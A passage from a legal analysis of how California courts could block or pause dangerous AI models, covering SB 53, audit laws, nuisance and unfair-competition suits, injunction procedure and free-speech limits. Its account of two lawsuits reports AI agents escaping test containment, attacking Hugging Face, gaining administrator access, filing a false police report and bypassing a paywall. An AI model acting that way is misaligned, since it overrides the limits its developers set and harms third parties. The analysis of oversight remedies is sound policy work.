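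Newsom signed SB 53 even though it also selects models mainly by size. This is probably because a mistake about which companies must publish reports does much less harm than a mistake about which models the state can block. If so, his 2024 objection to selecting models by size would apply with more force to Anthropic's proposal than to SB 53. Lawmakers could partly meet that objection by letting courts block a model based on the danger it poses, whatever its size.

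### Where Anthropic's proposal would fit

Much of the proposal could go into SB 53 as amendments, though some of it would also affect the two auditing laws.

| Part of the proposal | Present law | What lawmakers would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold of danger | SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but not "serious risk", and has no test of how near the harm must be | Define whichever of these terms the court power uses |
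| Auditors inside leading companies | SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for auditors but don't make developers use them | Add a duty to host auditors to SB 53 |
| Evaluators who report to the attorney general | AB 1405 requires auditors to report to the company | Add a duty to report dangers to the state |
| A state-run fund to pay auditors | SB 813 lets companies pay their assessors directly | Create the fund and forbid direct payment |
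| Public risk reports every six months | SB 53 requires public reports at release and confidential summaries on internal use | Add a fixed schedule for public reports |
| The attorney general as enforcer | SB 53 allows suits for civil penalties | Allow suits for injunctions |
| A power to block a model | None | Create a new duty or a new ground for a court order |

The clause in SB 813 that makes audits voluntary probably wouldn't block a requirement for embedded auditors, because it provides only that SB 813's own chapter of the law doesn't require audits. The Legislature could add the requirement to SB 53 without changing the clause, although it might want to amend SB 813 anyway to avoid confusion.

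An embedded auditor might not be conducting an "audit" as AB 1405 defines it. A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer has followed its framework would probably qualify, but testing whether a model can take over a water treatment plant might not, unless the framework called for that test. Without a broader definition, an auditor whose evidence could lead to a court order might be exempt from the registry's conflict-of-interest rules.

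Paying for the auditors would also require new law. AB 1405 creates an AI Auditors Registration Fund, but it is funded by fees that auditors pay, and the money is for running the registry. For the fund Anthropic proposes, lawmakers would have to decide how much each developer owes and who sets the fees that auditors charge.

The attorney general would need better access to information that the state already collects. SB 53 expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services share incident reports and employees' reports with other agencies, but this provision doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. The office must also limit those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The attorney general might therefore have to go to court over an unreleased model without having seen the developer's latest assessment of it, unless the office agreed that the attorney general's staff needed it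 or they obtained it by subpoena.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A power to block deployment under this definition would still allow outside testing, which is useful, but it would not cover a company's use of its own model. To match the reported letter, lawmakers would have to mention internal use and further development separately.

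Lawmakers would also have to choose what the judge enforces. They could copy SB 1047 and forbid developers to release or use a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer that did so would be breaking the law even if no evaluator had noticed the danger, and might face penalties for a good-faith judgment. Lawmakers could instead let a judge order a pause after a finding of danger, without treating the developer as having done anything wrong. This is closer to the sentence in Anthropic's letter, which depends on what a review finds and doesn't mention a violation. It would probably also make companies more willing to show evaluators bad results, since those could lead to a delay but not a penalty.

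## Can a court already block an AI model under existing law?

A California court can order a business to stop a dangerous or deceptive practice, even though SB 53 gives no one a way to block a model. The attorney general can seek such an order mainly under the state's Unfair Competition Law or public nuisance law. A judge could probably use either against an unreleased model, but no court seems to have done so. Two lawsuits that began in San Francisco in November 2026 may show how far these laws reach.

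### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It covers far more than competition between companies. California Attorney General Bonta, for example, invoked it against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia in his *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so the attorney general can sometimes get an injunction against a breach of a statute that provides only for fines. This might work with SB 53, but only to make a developer follow its own framework and meet its reporting duties. The state's computer crime law looks more promising after this year's hacks. But it mostly applies to people who act "knowingly", and a developer could argue that none of its staff knew what its AI agents were doing.

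A practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. California courts have never settled on one test of unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, while others require a link to a public policy expressed in existing law. The state could argue under the first test that running a dangerous model without proper containment exposes the public to a large risk for little benefit. It might rely on the Legislature's findings about catastrophic risk in SB 53 to meet the second test.

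A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public. If a developer promises to test every model in a sealed-off environment and doesn't, a judge can order it to stop making the promise. The developer could comply and keep offering the model, so the state would probably need one of the other grounds to block the model itself.

The law also allows an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice. A plan to release a dangerous model next month could be enough if the judge agreed that the release would be unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. An order can also restrict one use of a model and leave the rest on the market. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a private lawsuit in which the plaintiff wants a judge to make OpenAI stop providing therapy through ChatGPT.

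### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. In California, it can be anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable use of property, if it affects a considerable number of people at once. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, which courts generally judge by weighing the harm against the social value of the activity. A court can order whoever is responsible to abate the nuisance, meaning to end it or make it safe.

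The state doesn't have to show that anyone has sold or released the model. California courts have treated a fire hazard as a public nuisance before anything burned. The same reasoning might apply to a developer that runs a model skilled at hacking, with its guardrails off, on machines that can reach the internet. It fits the company in the water treatment plant hypothetical fairly well, because one of that company's agents had already escaped.

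A model that has produced alarming results only in tests would be harder to block. The state would have to persuade a judge that the danger was more than speculation, and expert witnesses might disagree. If the harm would come from criminals using the model after its release, the company could also argue that the criminals, not the company, would be creating the nuisance.

Courts have been inconsistent about applying nuisance law to products. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance claim against several opioid makers. Frontier developers would find it hard to deny that they knew of AI's dangers, since they have written about them at length.

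### The advocacy groups' lawsuit

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The four nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

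The groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The halt's length and scope are less clear. Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that it would last until the companies can address the risks. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) refers to advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks", which might be narrower than all new models. A judge would have to decide which models a halt applies to before ordering one, because a freeze on every new model would cover a small translation program as well as the next version of Claude.

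The groups are suing only under the Unfair Competition Law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, including computer systems. That wording is close to California's definition of a nuisance, so the groups are probably arguing that the companies' practices are unlawful because they create a nuisance.

As evidence, the groups cite several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups also cite the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire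 insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The newsletter article *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) calls the evidence that AI systems had circumvented safety controls credible but the claims about existential threats speculative. If a judge agrees, the nonprofits will have trouble winning a halt to all new models, because they would probably need the more speculative dangers to justify it. The incidents they can document would justify a narrower order to contain agents better.

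The companies may also argue that the groups have no right to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threats from the companies' models. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna, though it did not let organisations count the cost of the lawsuit itself. The groups therefore have a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement.

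Anthropic became a defendant in this case four weeks after it told Newsom that courts should be able to block risky models. But the groups are asking for much more than Anthropic proposed. They want to stop new models from five companies at once, without an evaluator's finding about any particular model.

The case is at a very early stage. The companies did not immediately respond to Swenson's requests for comment. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies, seek halt to new AI model development* (Dino, 2026), published on 17 November, reported only that the groups had sued, and there seem to be no later reports of a hearing or ruling. Defendants in California civil cases normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the companies probably had until at least mid-December.

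### Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on both the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight that it did not provide, and of endangering the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He says hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

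Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was one of many failures. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In one case, Bonta says, a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

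The title of the complaint sets out the main kinds of relief that Bonta wants. Xinhua gives more detail:

- orders requiring OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and abate the nuisance;
- a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- the return of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- the surrender of any profits from the violations.

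The penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement that reached a customer.

Bonta is suing over experimental models, and an injunction could restrict their use, though press accounts of the lawsuit do not mention a request to block a model. A judge might, for example, forbid OpenAI to run experimental models that lack safeguards unless it cut them off from the internet and had staff watching them. If OpenAI couldn't meet those conditions, it would have to stop the experiments. In practice, this would be a pause on internal use, which Anthropic wants judges to be able to order.

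OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. There seem to be no reports of a ruling in this case or the advocacy groups' case. Florida's Attorney General has also tried nuisance law, asking a court to make OpenAI abate a "dangerous public nuisance".

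### What a dedicated statute would add

Bonta sued four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, when he could cite a known victim and OpenAI's admissions. If he had learned in June that OpenAI was about to test a model skilled at hacking in an insecure sandbox, he would have had to persuade a judge that a test that had hurt nobody was an unfair business practice or a public nuisance. Under a dedicated statute, a finding of serious danger could be enough for a court to block the model. The two sides would still argue about whether the model was dangerous, but not about whether a law written for other problems applied to it.

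Anthropic's proposal would also give the attorney general better evidence before a lawsuit began. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An embedded auditor could have reported the escapes as they happened. Now that he has sued, Bonta can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but this often takes months.

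Neither of the older laws specifies how dangerous a model must be before a court can stop it. A defined threshold would help both sides, and developers would know in advance what kind of finding could halt a release. But a high threshold would exclude many real dangers. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of a catastrophe, so a statute limited to catastrophic risk might not have supported Bonta's lawsuit unless he could show that worse escapes were likely. Lawmakers would have good reason to keep the older laws available for smaller dangers.

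Lawmakers could also control who may sue. The attorney general, California's 58 district attorneys, some city and county lawyers, and private parties who have lost money or property can seek injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law, so two judges could give the same developer conflicting orders. Anthropic's proposal leaves the decision to sue to the attorney general, but passing it would not automatically stop others from suing under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law's remedies are additional to those in other laws unless the Legislature expressly provides otherwise.

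The advocacy groups would probably resist a clause that barred their lawsuits, with good reason. An attorney general who was timid or friendly to the industry could leave a dangerous model in use if no one else could ask a court to block it. Lawmakers could compromise by letting only the attorney general seek orders against whole models and letting others sue over narrower harms.

### Reasons to leave the law alone

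Someone who thinks existing law is enough could point out that Bonta needed no new statute to sue one of the leading AI companies over models it had not released. Broad laws also cover dangers that lawmakers did not foresee, whereas SB 53's precise list of reportable incidents did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A new statute might weaken the older laws if judges took it as a sign that the Legislature thought those laws did not apply to AI. Lawmakers could avoid that by adding a sentence that preserves other remedies.

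This argument works better for dangers that have already led to harm than for a model that an evaluator has found dangerous but that has not yet hurt anyone. In the second case, the state would be relying on an untested reading of both laws. A victory for Bonta would show that courts can punish careless testing and order a company to test more safely, but not necessarily that they can stop a release. Becerra, who was attorney general from 2017 to 2021, seems to think the office needs more power. Johnson reported that Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

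Critics can also object that such lawsuits require judges to make policy. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are wary of the idea that anyone can sue to stop AI before a disaster. The objection is especially serious in the advocacy groups' case, because a single judge would have to weigh the possibility of human extinction against the medicines and scientific discoveries that new models might produce. An order would also bind only five companies, so Amazon, Microsoft and developers in China could keep developing models.

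Judges are often reluctant to take on questions like these. California courts sometimes decline Unfair Competition Law claims that would draw them into complex economic policy. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought the Legislature should deal with such problems. That ruling does not bind California judges, but OpenAI's lawyers may well cite it.

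A statute would address much of this objection. Elected lawmakers would authorise courts to block dangerous models and set the test for how much danger is too much. A judge would decide only whether a particular model met that test. The developer could still raise constitutional defences, including free speech, but it would have less reason to complain that the state had singled it out, because the same rules would apply to every large developer.

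## What would the state have to prove, and how fast could a judge act?

A lawsuit over a dangerous model could take more than a year to reach trial, and by then the developer would probably have replaced it. The most important ruling would therefore come early, when the attorney general asks for a preliminary injunction. At that stage the state doesn't have to prove its whole case, and in an emergency a judge can stop the model within a day or two. Keeping the order in force during an appeal may be harder.

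### How judges decide

A California judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and which side a wrong decision would hurt more before then. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), Chief Justice Bird described the goal as minimising the harm a mistaken early ruling could cause.

A strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker showing on the other. In *Butt v. State of California*, Justice Baxter (1992) applied this sliding scale to a school district in Richmond, near San Francisco, that had run out of money and planned to close its schools six weeks early. Parents asked a judge to make the state keep them open. No court had settled whether the state had such a duty, but 31,500 students were about to lose those weeks of teaching, and the judge granted the order.

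A judge must refuse the request if the plaintiff has no possibility of winning, however severe the harm. The attorney general would therefore need evidence that the particular model met the legal test for danger, and just describing a pandemic it might cause wouldn't be enough.

If a statute let courts block any model that posed a serious risk, the state would have to prove that the risk existed, not that a disaster would happen. The state could therefore be likely to win even if a disaster was unlikely. For example, if a judge was 90% sure that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the statute counted a 1% chance as a serious risk, the state would be very likely to win. If lawmakers adopted the near-term test that Stanciuc describes, the state would also have to show that the harm could come soon.

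### The easier test for governments

IT Corporation ran a hazardous waste site in Imperial County, California. The county believed the company's permit covered only geothermal and pesticide waste. A county official found that about 66% of the waste that arrived over two months came from other industries. The county sought an injunction under a zoning ordinance that specifically allowed one.

Bird reasoned that when lawmakers ban an activity and authorise injunctions against it, they have already decided that it causes significant public harm. In such cases a judge follows these steps:

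1. The government shows that it is reasonably probable that it will prove the violation. The judge then presumes that refusing the injunction would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant.
2. The defendant can answer by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the judge compares the actual harms and considers them alongside the strength of the government's case.

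IT Corporation failed to show grave harm. It stood to lose substantial revenue, but it could still accept the waste that its permit allowed.

A large AI developer would be in a similar position if a judge blocked its newest model, because it could keep selling the older ones. A startup with only one model would have a much stronger argument, because it might go bankrupt. A ban on internal use could also seriously harm a large developer whose engineers depend on the model. Either company might never recover its losses. Private plaintiffs usually have to post a bond to compensate the defendant if an injunction turns out to be wrong, but California exempts the state.

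Bonta can probably already claim the presumption in his lawsuit against OpenAI, since the Unfair Competition Law specifically allows injunctions. Whether it would apply under a new AI statute depends on the wording. *IT Corp.* concerned a violation, so if lawmakers let judges pause a model after finding it dangerous, without treating the developer as a lawbreaker, the developer could argue that the Legislature hadn't banned anything and that the presumption didn't apply. Lawmakers could avoid this argument by writing the presumption into the statute.

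The statute's drafters would also need to be careful about what a final judgment could cover. Baxter wrote that a preliminary order can go only as far as the relief the plaintiff is likely to get at trial. If the statute authorised orders only against a model's release, a judge could not rely on it to ban internal use while the case continued.

### A small chance of disaster against a month's revenue

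Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million in the first month after releasing a model. If the state is right, releasing it now has a 1% chance of leading to a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage. A month's delay would let the developer remove that risk.

The expected damage is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which is a fifth of the revenue the company would lose. By this measure the release should go ahead. The delay would be worth its cost only if the chance of an attack were above 5%.

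The $50 million probably overstates the company's loss, because some customers would buy the model a month later. But the $10 million may overstate the benefit of waiting. If a month's work only halved the risk, the delay would prevent $5 million in expected damage.

Counting deaths may not change the answer. US agencies assign a dollar value to preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and the Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million. At that value, 50 deaths amount to about $650 million, which is less than the damage from the cyberattack. Disasters far above SB 53's thresholds make a larger difference.

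| Possible disaster | Estimated loss | Expected loss at a 1% chance | Larger or smaller than $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack just reaching SB 53's threshold | $1 billion | $10 million | Smaller |
| 50 deaths | $650 million | $6.5 million | Smaller |
| Much larger cyberattack | $10 billion | $100 million | Larger |
| Biological attack that kills 10,000 people | $130 billion | $1.3 billion | Larger |

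The $10 billion cyberattack is plausible, because the White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, did about that much damage. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, any chance of it above 1 in 2,600 would justify the delay.

The calculation so far assumes the state is right about the model. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed a formula that accounts for the chance of error. A judge would grant the injunction if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge denies the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

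If the state has a 70% chance of winning, the $1 billion cyberattack puts $7 million on the state's side and $15 million on the company's, so the judge would refuse the order. With the $10 billion attack, the state's side rises to $70 million and the judge would grant it. With 10,000 lives at stake, the judge would grant the order even if the state had only a 10% chance of winning, because the state's side would be $130 million and the company's $45 million. This is roughly how the sliding scale from *Butt* works.

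California judges do not decide by this sum. Under the *IT Corp.* presumption, the weighing would start in the state's favour, and judges generally treat deaths, unlike lost sales, as irreparable. They would also have good reason to distrust the inputs, because nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack, and changing the estimate from 1% to 0.1% or 10% would often reverse the result. The sum still helps identify what the two sides would be arguing about, which is how bad the worst plausible outcome is and whether a delay would prevent it.

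### Proving a harm that has not happened

A plaintiff ordinarily has to present evidence of the harm it would suffer before trial, as the California Court of Appeal (2015) noted, quoting an earlier state Supreme Court ruling. This was easy in *Butt* because the district had announced the day its schools would close. Sometimes the future harm depends mainly on a question of law. The state did not need scientific evidence to predict what Shasta County would do under a measure that would have required voters to show photo identification and eliminated voting by mail. A judge stopped the county from enforcing the measure in August, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta and Secretary of State Weber Secure Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

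A case about an AI model would depend much more on disputed facts. In the hypothetical case of the water treatment plants, the model took over the control software in 9 of 40 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 38%. Even 12% would be alarming, so the company's lawyers would do better to dispute the test's realism than the rate. They could argue that real plants have alarms and manual valves that the copies lacked.

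The developer could also argue that blocking its model would protect nobody because a competitor already sells one that can do the same thing. The state would need to test both models to answer that. Its answer would be strong if the new model succeeded nine times and the competitor's never did, but weak if they performed equally well.

The judge would probably not be an expert on any of this. Judges often rule on preliminary injunctions based on sworn written statements, which makes it hard to tell whether an expert's confidence is justified. But a California judge can hear witnesses in person and appoint an independent expert. Judges must exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. In 2012, the California Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to reject a forecast that a small dental implant company would have earned hundreds of millions of dollars. That rule could hurt either side,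 since a developer's estimate of its lost revenue may be as speculative as the state's estimate of the danger.

The trial judge's view of the experts would matter a great deal. Bird wrote that when the evidence conflicts, an appeals court should overturn the decision only if the judge went beyond the bounds of reason. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same test, and both rulings might survive appeal.

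Some of the best evidence, such as the auditor's account of how to attack a water plant, would be dangerous to publish. California judges can seal court records only if they find an interest that outweighs the public's right to see them, and they must seal no more than necessary. The state would probably file a short public account and ask the judge to read the technical details privately. The company's lawyers and experts would still need to see those details to challenge them, so the judge would have to limit who could read them and where.

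Sealing can fail because of simple mistakes. In a 2023 federal case in San Francisco over Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard, someone blacked out confidential Sony figures with a marker pen, but reporters could still read them. A similar mistake that exposed instructions for an attack would be much worse.

The state might find it easier to show harm if the company had withheld information. The California Court of Appeal (2023) ruled that a judge weighing the harms should have counted the harm to the public interest in informed decision-making. That case was decided under different law, but the attorney general could argue that hiding a required risk assessment harms the public immediately, even if the model has not yet hurt anyone.

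### From emergency application to hearing

An ordinary motion would be too slow for a model due out in three weeks. The motion requires at least 16 court days' notice, which is just over three weeks, and Advocate Magazine's *Ex parte applications in personal injury court* points out that many courts have no free hearing date until much later.

The attorney general would instead make an emergency application. Under the California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.1150. Preliminary injunctions and bonds* (2026), the state would first file its complaint. Its lawyers would then appear in person to ask for a temporary restraining order and an order to show cause, which sets a hearing where the company can argue against a preliminary injunction. The California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.1203. Time of notice to other parties* (2025) requires the lawyers to notify the company by 10 a.m. on the court day before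 they appear, unless exceptional circumstances justify less time.

A judge can issue a restraining order without notifying the company if great or irreparable harm would occur before the company could appear in court. This might be justified if the company planned to publish the model's weights, since a warning could lead it to publish them sooner. But California's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 527* (2011) doesn't let a judge grant the longer-lasting preliminary injunction without notice.

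In the hypothetical case, where the attorney general sues on a Friday, the steps would look like this:

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| The state tells the company that it will seek an emergency order | By 10 a.m. on Thursday |
| The state files its complaint and asks for a restraining order | Friday |
| The judge grants or refuses the restraining order | Friday or soon afterwards |
| The judge hears arguments on a preliminary injunction | Within 15 days of a restraining order issued without notice, or 22 days for good cause; otherwise, on a date the judge sets |
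| The state presents a written injunction for the judge to sign | Within one court day of the judge's decision, unless the judge allows longer |
| The company appeals | Usually within 60 days of formal notice of the injunction |
| The Court of Appeal rules | Often more than a year later, unless it speeds up the case |

The 15-day limit protects a company that had no chance to respond to the restraining order. If the company had notice, the wait for a hearing can be longer. In a dispute over an oil pipeline, the Santa Barbara County Superior Court issued a restraining order on 3 June 2025 and set the hearing for 18 July, 45 days later.

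The state would also have to explain why it couldn't wait for a normal hearing. The Orange County Superior Court's *Probate Ex Parte Procedures*, citing a statewide rule, require an emergency application to include a sworn statement, based on personal knowledge, that shows irreparable harm, immediate danger or a statutory basis for acting. The auditor who ran the tests would therefore be a better witness than an official who had only read the report. A new AI law could itself provide the statutory basis.

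In *People v. Synanon Foundation, Inc.* (Franson, 1979), a district attorney sought an emergency order to close a private airport that Synanon, a drug rehabilitation group, was running without the required permit. The judge refused because the district attorney had not shown that any injury would occur before an ordinary hearing. A court later closed the airport while the case continued.

Past cases suggest that a judge can move quickly when the deadline is fixed and the facts are fairly clear. The judge in *Butt* ruled from the bench 12 days after the parents sued. In *IT Corp.*, the judge had to work out what an ambiguous permit covered and what kinds of waste had arrived. The hearings took nine days over three months, and the injunction came about six months after the county sued. An AI case could have a deadline as tight as the one in *Butt*, with evidence at least as contested as in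 *IT Corp.* If the state could show enough danger in its initial filing, a judge might therefore use a restraining order to keep the model off the market while the experts prepared.

### Orders that forbid and orders that compel

If the company appealed, the injunction's wording could determine whether it stayed in force. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that compels someone to act, but not one that forbids an act. The rule is meant to keep things as they are until the appeals court decides. Justice Kruger (2021), in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors*, gave the example of a fence across a path that a neighbour has the right to use. An appeal suspends an order to remove the fence, but an order not to park on the path takes effect at once.

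An order not to release a model clearly forbids something, so it would remain in force. A ban on continued internal use probably would too. In a 1916 case that Kruger discusses, San Francisco was allegedly running more streetcars on a company's tracks than their agreement allowed. An order to stop counted as forbidding, even though the city had been running the cars for some time. But an order limiting how much water the city could store in a reservoir counted as compelling, because it made the city give up a right it claimed to have. A developer could argue that a ban on using its own model does the same.

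Orders to delete a model's weights, build a shutdown system or let an auditor into the company would require a developer to act. A developer that appealed such an order could put off complying for a year or more. A judge could instead forbid the company to run the model unless an auditor was present, and that order would be more likely to take effect immediately. But rewording an order as a ban won't always work, because judges look at what an order does in practice.

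Even with this distinction, the state keeps its advantage when it first asks for an order. According to the law firm Severson's summary of one ruling, the *IT Corp.* presumption also applies when the government wants to compel an act, though judges examine such orders more closely.

Lawmakers could exempt orders against dangerous AI models from the automatic suspension, as they already have for orders to prevent or clean up releases of hazardous substances. Such an exception would be easy to write. Kruger suggested that the Legislature might reconsider the rule more generally, because an appeal can take a long time and the winning side may suffer serious harm while it waits.

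Appeals courts have discretion to suspend even an order that forbids something while an appeal is under way. This happened this summer to Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. On 27 July a judge barred it from running two charging lots in Santa Monica between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., after neighbours complained about noise and lights. The same judge refused on 7 August to suspend the order, according to *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026).

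A week later, the Court of Appeal temporarily suspended the order before the city had filed its response (City of Santa Monica, *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction*, 2026). The court then extended the suspension for the rest of the appeal (Hall, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, 2026). The order had been in force for 18 days. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the judge was right about the nuisance.

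A similar gap could be disastrous in an AI case. Santa Monica's residents can have quiet nights again if the city wins, but a developer that published its model's weights during a suspension could never recall them. Appeals courts do consider such differences. Kruger wrote that a discretionary suspension is appropriate when an appeal raises difficult legal questions and a later victory would otherwise be worthless. The first appeal under a new AI law would certainly raise difficult questions, including constitutional ones. But a developer whose release was delayed would probably still benefit from winning its appeal, whereas a win for the state could be worthless if the weights were already public.

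The company could also go back to the trial judge and ask to have the injunction changed or dissolved. California's Code of Civil Procedure, in a section quoted by the legal research site Trellis, allows this when the facts change materially. A developer that had retrained its model could present new test results within weeks, which would usually be a better use of its time than a long appeal over an old version.

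### Mergers and drug factories

US merger law gives officials time to prepare before they go to court. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies generally must wait another 30 days after providing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can then ask a judge for a preliminary injunction. The judge has to predict how the merger would affect competition, because the law forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition".

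In the Microsoft case, the FTC asked the federal court to block the deal temporarily on 12 June 2023, almost 17 months after the companies announced it. The judge issued a temporary restraining order the next day, heard five days of evidence later that month, and refused the preliminary injunction on 11 July. She could decide a complicated dispute in a month partly because both sides had already spent more than a year collecting evidence.

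California's attorney general would have no such head start. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. A waiting period of perhaps 30 days after an auditor receives the final model would give the state time to prepare a case and might reduce the need for emergency orders. But it would also delay the release of every safe model, so lawmakers might want to limit it to models that showed dangerous abilities in earlier tests.

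US drug law, by contrast, allows the Food and Drug Administration to ask the Justice Department to seek an injunction against a factory that breaks manufacturing rules, even if nobody has found a contaminated pill. The law treats drugs from such a factory as adulterated, so the government can prove its case with inspection records, without predicting how many patients will fall ill.

Lawmakers could write similar rules for AI, such as one forbidding developers to run a model with dangerous hacking skills on internet-connected machines without specified safeguards. An auditor could show a judge the network settings, which would be much easier than proving the probability of a catastrophe. The judge could also use the *IT Corp.* presumption, since the company would have broken a specific rule. But lawmakers would have to decide in advance which precautions matter, and Anthropic objected in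 2024 that nobody yet knew.

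## Would such an order survive constitutional and federal challenges?

An order to stop using a dangerous model inside a company would probably survive a constitutional challenge. An order against publishing a model's weights might not, because the developer could argue that publication is speech. Congress could also pass a law overriding California's power to issue such orders, though it had not done so by the end of November 2026.

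Having a judge approve each order answers some objections, mainly those about unfair procedure. It does little to answer others, because state judges, like state agencies, cannot override federal law. Developers might raise all of these objections before the attorney general sought any order. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block another California AI law before the state enforced it (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

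### Orders that stop a publication

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens. US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, even when the government could punish the speaker afterwards.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn a state judge's injunction closing a Minneapolis newspaper. Officials whom the newspaper had accused of protecting gangsters had obtained the injunction under a state public nuisance law. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that some restraints might be valid, such as a wartime ban on revealing when troopships would sail. But neither the state judge's approval nor the nuisance label was enough to make this order constitutional.

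Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the administration, 17 days after the first article appeared. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Byron White noted that Congress had not authorised injunctions of this kind.

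Stewart's test is far stricter than the one California judges normally use for preliminary injunctions, under which even a 1% chance of an enormous disaster might be enough. A model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster would not "surely" cause one, so the outcome could depend on whether the judge treated releasing the model as speech.

The government won an injunction in *United States v. Progressive* (1979) that stopped *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author had pieced it together from unclassified sources. Judge Robert Warren distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers because it was technical and because Congress had expressly authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act. He also feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case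 about six months later, after a Madison newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information.

Like Warren's order, a court order against a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would concern technical knowledge and a risk of mass death, and a statute would authorise it. But Warren was a single trial judge making a preliminary ruling, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could review it. The way the case ended also points to a practical weakness, because the state would lose most of its reason for blocking a model if a competitor published a similar one during the lawsuit.

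### Is a model speech or conduct?

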